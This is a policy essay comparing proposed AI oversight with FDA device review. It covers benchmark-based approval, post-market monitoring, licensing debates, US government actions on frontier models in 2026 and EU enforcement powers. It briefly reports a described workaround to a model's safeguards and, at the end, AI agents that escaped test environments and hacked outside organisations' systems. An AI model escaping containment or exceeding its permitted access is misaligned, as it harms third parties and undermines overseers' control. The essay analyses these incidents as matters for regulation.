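The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis runs from giving information to directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the FDA's examples, some of which Innolitics lists, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, although both functions only give information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics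 for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A maker cannot lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to the output.

For review before sale, the FDA is considering something like the way medicine examines doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet, and nobody could do so for a device that accepts any question. The maker would instead run the device through benchmarks in four areas:

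- safety, including whether the device recognises emergencies and admits uncertainty
- clinical skill, such as asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses
- consistency across different wordings, long conversations and groups of patients
- for devices that act, whether they plan safely and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible

Excessive caution counts as a failure too. A device that sent everyone to hospital would do badly.

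The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the device on old patient records, or in a hospital with the outputs hidden from staff. It could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

This is the part of the FDA's work most relevant to frontier models, because it samples broad abilities instead of checking one narrow claim. But exams work for doctors partly because a person who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly also read a clock or remember what the patient said a minute ago. A model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do, so a good score is weaker evidence of abilities the exam didn't test.

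The FDA would also evaluate only "the final user-facing device", not the foundation model beneath it. Many makers will build on another company's model. That model can affect what the device refuses to answer and how its versions change, yet the maker may know little about how it works (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). The FDA therefore asks whether foundation model developers might voluntarily give it a confidential master file. The file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's promises to announce updates. Device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. Filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

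A voluntary file is a weak tool because, as the FDA recognises, developers may have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that sells mainly to programmers has little reason to do paperwork for a hospital app. The device maker's most pressing problem is that when the foundation model changes overnight, the device may change too, even if the maker has done nothing. Innolitics has proposed rerunning the device's tests every night to catch this, and a contract that fixes the model's version would also help.

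### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker promises closer monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for gradual declines in performance.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through review, strongly favours monitoring after release. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a device and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring also catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical. She points out that the FDA has said before that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant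 to accept this. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns against letting the grid become a new classification system by default. It asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions instead of claims about general "competency". That's a fair request from a company with a specific product, but it depends on an intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Hospitals and doctors worry more about who takes the blame. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance,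 arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Device makers had already resisted broad monitoring duties. According to MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed argued in comments on an earlier FDA request that existing quality rules were robust and that duplicating them could harm patients and innovation.

The FDA is trying a related trade in its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025. Certain makers of digital health devices can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while patients in a Medicare payment programme use the devices and the makers collect data on the results. This "enforcement discretion" is not authorisation, and the pilot is not specifically about generative AI.

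There are good reasons to be wary of going much further in trading review before release for monitoring afterwards. The FDA's doubts about such monitoring were one reason the proposed radiology exemption failed, and drug companies have often left promised follow-up studies unfinished. Once a product is earning money, its maker has less reason to hurry with a study that might hurt sales. An authorisation that expired unless the maker delivered the data would change that incentive.

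Frontier developers are in some ways better placed than device makers to monitor and fix their products after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search conversations for signs of misuse and withdraw a bad update from every user at once. It loses both abilities when it publishes a model's weights, because it can't see what people do with their copies or recall them. Monitoring also works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. A regulator could reasonably rely on it to catch poor coding advice, but it would be reckless to rely on it to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

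## Who would decide: expertise, independence and legal authority

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results, and no US agency has a general power to keep an AI model off the market. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, has made a strong case for such a power. Its report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats control over market entry as the main source of the FDA's strength, though it does not endorse a new agency.

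### What a veto buys

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a veto gives a company a reason to test its product. AI Now considers fines a weaker incentive because rich technology firms often budget for them in advance. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a month, and the fine for skipping a required test is $50 million. If the test would delay the launch by more than about a day and a half, paying the fine is cheaper, whereas a regulator with a veto could block the launch until the developer ran the test.

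Requiring evidence also produces knowledge. AI Now cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA publishes much of what it receives, and doctors and insurers can still turn down a drug it has approved.

AI Now wants AI developers to demonstrate benefits as well as safety, as drug companies do. That makes sense for a program that reads medical scans, but a general-purpose model has no single benefit to measure, and its customers may judge its usefulness better than a regulator would.

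### The case against a new agency

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out the main objections in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They doubt that regulating AI draws on a single body of expertise. Judging a self-driving car takes different knowledge from judging a music app, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. This is a serious problem for a central agency like Tutt's, which would regulate both hiring software and surgical assistants. It is less serious for an agency that only tests frontier models for a few abilities, such as hacking or weapon design, because those tests need the same specialists whoever the models' customers are.

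Thierer and Chilson also expect the agency to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. They argue that leading firms would help write the rules and could use them to burden competitors. They note that senators warmly received OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he asked for licensing in 2023.

AI Now concedes that the FDA relies on fees from the companies it reviews, that it has to account to them for its budget, and that staff move back and forth between the agency and industry. Congress could fund AI reviews from taxes or from a levy that companies can't negotiate. It could also stop examiners from going straight to work for a company they have examined, but this would make examiners harder to recruit.

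Even an honest agency could favour large firms. A $20 million review is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Exempting small developers would spare them this cost, but customers may then prefer models the government has reviewed. Small and open-source labs already worry that the voluntary US reviews will have this effect, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

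Reviewing every update would also cause delays. Developers update their systems weekly or even daily, and Thierer and Chilson warn that many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by approving routine updates in advance and keeping full reviews for large jumps in ability. The full reviews would still delay better tools, including for people who defend computer networks.

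Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and that the temptation to do so is greater when the product produces speech. Copying the FDA would not remove this danger, because the president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner. A company is protected mostly by procedure: a statute that limits what officials may consider, a requirement that they explain decisions in writing, and a court that can overrule them. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but acknowledges that an established process of that kind leaves companies better protected than informal pressure does.

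### Who would do the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the closest thing the United States has to an AI reviewer. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements.

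CAISI is much smaller than the FDA's device programme. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The 2022 law renewing device fees was expected to raise about $1.78 billion over five years, or some $356 million a year, and the FDA also receives taxpayers' money. But the FDA authorises thousands of devices a year, so the fees come to very roughly $100,000 per device. If CAISI tested 20 models a year on $10 million, it would have $500,000 for each. That might pay for a set of automated tests, but it wouldn't cover much of the weeks of work by experts who can break into a model or judge whether its advice on viruses would work.

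Experts who could review advanced AI are hard for the government to hire. The general federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay senior researchers several times that. Congress faced a milder version of this problem at the FDA, and in 2016 it let the agency pay some scientists up to $400,000, the president's salary. An agency reviewing AI would need at least that much freedom to set pay.

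In Europe, outside organisations called notified bodies do much of the device review. National authorities appoint them, and the maker of a riskier device chooses one and pays it to examine the product's documents and inspect the company. The maker can't sell the device without the notified body's certificate. This system spreads the work and lets reviewers pay market salaries, but a reviewer that is too strict may lose customers.

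The system failed badly with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified the company's quality system, announced its inspections in advance, so company staff could hide the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires unannounced inspections at least once every five years.

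The two leading American developers have recently given outside assessors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

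Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR's staff may well learn more than a visiting official would, especially about models that a company uses only internally. But a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change, whereas Anthropic can release a model even if METR publishes a worrying report about it. A notified body can block the sale of a medical device but sees less of the company that makes it. A government could combine inside access with power over release by choosing the assessors itself, paying them from a common fund and making release depend on their findings.

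### Washington reviews frontier models

In 2026 the US government began influencing the release of frontier models without first creating an agency to do it. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug".

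According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new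 models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only those people, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. It involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

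The legal basis was unclear too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely source as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cover every foreigner in the world, including those living in the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules are a strained fit. The most obvious alternative was a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created it.

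According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the shutdown lasted 19 days, and Anthropic brought Fable back with tighter safeguards. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 while the models were still offline, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says officials had asked for this and objects to making such a process "the long-term default". In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company says it agreed because it saw cooperation as the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. The administration then gave its approval, and OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July.

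Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline and showed it to selected companies but chose not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. A mixed group of officials conducts the reviews. During the 30 days, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. These restrictions could reduce the risk from models that developers use before release.

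The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Review before release matters most for these models because a developer can't recall them. The exclusion may have political or legal reasons, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds.

In the autumn the White House turned to companies' internal controls. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". In October, a new task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission told developers to report incidents.

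On 3 December the White House announced that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will hire their own auditors, as European device makers do, but a bad audit won't automatically keep a model off the market.

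### A licence without a licensing law

Cato and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, seldom agree about regulation, but both concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. Cato called it "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that companies that refuse the tests can expect retaliation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amounted to a licence, though no single step did. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a limited launch and waited for approval.

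The administration's denial is in section 3(c), and in August a White House official was still calling the framework "voluntary", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). That describes the order correctly, but section 3(c) limits only that part of the order, and the government can still use other laws, such as export controls, against a developer. A company has to consider those laws when deciding whether to volunteer.

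The claim about retaliation goes slightly beyond the evidence. Anthropic lost access to the market even though it had not refused to cooperate, and it says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. OpenAI has not said that it agreed out of fear. The events do show that a company could take part in testing and still not know what would satisfy the government. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government had something close to a veto but no required tests.

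Device review looks very different:

| | FDA device review | US action on frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute written for medical products | A voluntary order, with export-control law used against Anthropic |
| Criteria | Published classes, special controls and guidance | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
| Time limit | A 90-day goal for most 510(k) decisions, excluding time spent waiting for the maker | Up to 30 days under the order, with no stated consequence if officials take longer |
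| Reasons | A written decision, and a public summary when the FDA clears a device | No written details of the concern about Fable |
| Appeal | A more senior FDA official, then a federal court | No set procedure; Anthropic negotiated with the White House |

Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

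Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to answer them, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. But De Mooy notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the tests classified.

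De Mooy would also let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline, unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This would protect companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency didn't finish its review in time. Congress would therefore have to fund the agency properly before adopting such a rule.

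Congress would have to act to make review compulsory. According to Just Security, the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and courts have become less willing to find large new powers in vague old laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", according to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota.

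### Whether approval would restrain speech

An American licensing law would also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Thierer and Chilson argue that if code is speech, then algorithms are too.

Courts have considered part of this question in disputes over export controls on encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, while recognising that the government may have an interest in what the code does. Neither case settles whether the First Amendment protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads for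 their meaning.

Whether a review counts as regulating speech would probably depend heavily on its purpose. ContaCT's output is a message to a doctor, yet few people would call the FDA's clearance of it censorship. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network similarly concerns what the software does. But if officials held back a model because of its answers about an election, they would plainly be regulating speech. A general-purpose model can both break into networks and answer questions about elections, so a statute would need to specify which abilities the agency may consider.

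The Constitution allows some licensing even of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it lacked safeguards. The Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film was not protected speech. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing law would need similar safeguards, and perhaps proof of a grave and immediate danger, so an unexplained letter with no deadline would be very hard to defend.

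### Europe's statutory powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's law on general-purpose AI models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which would be hard to treat as a routine expense. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

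Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the Commission's approval to launch. The Commission's power to restrict a model is closer to a device recall than to premarket approval.

The Commission may soon test these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can withdraw a model from the European market but may have no authority over a dangerous experiment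 conducted before the model's release.
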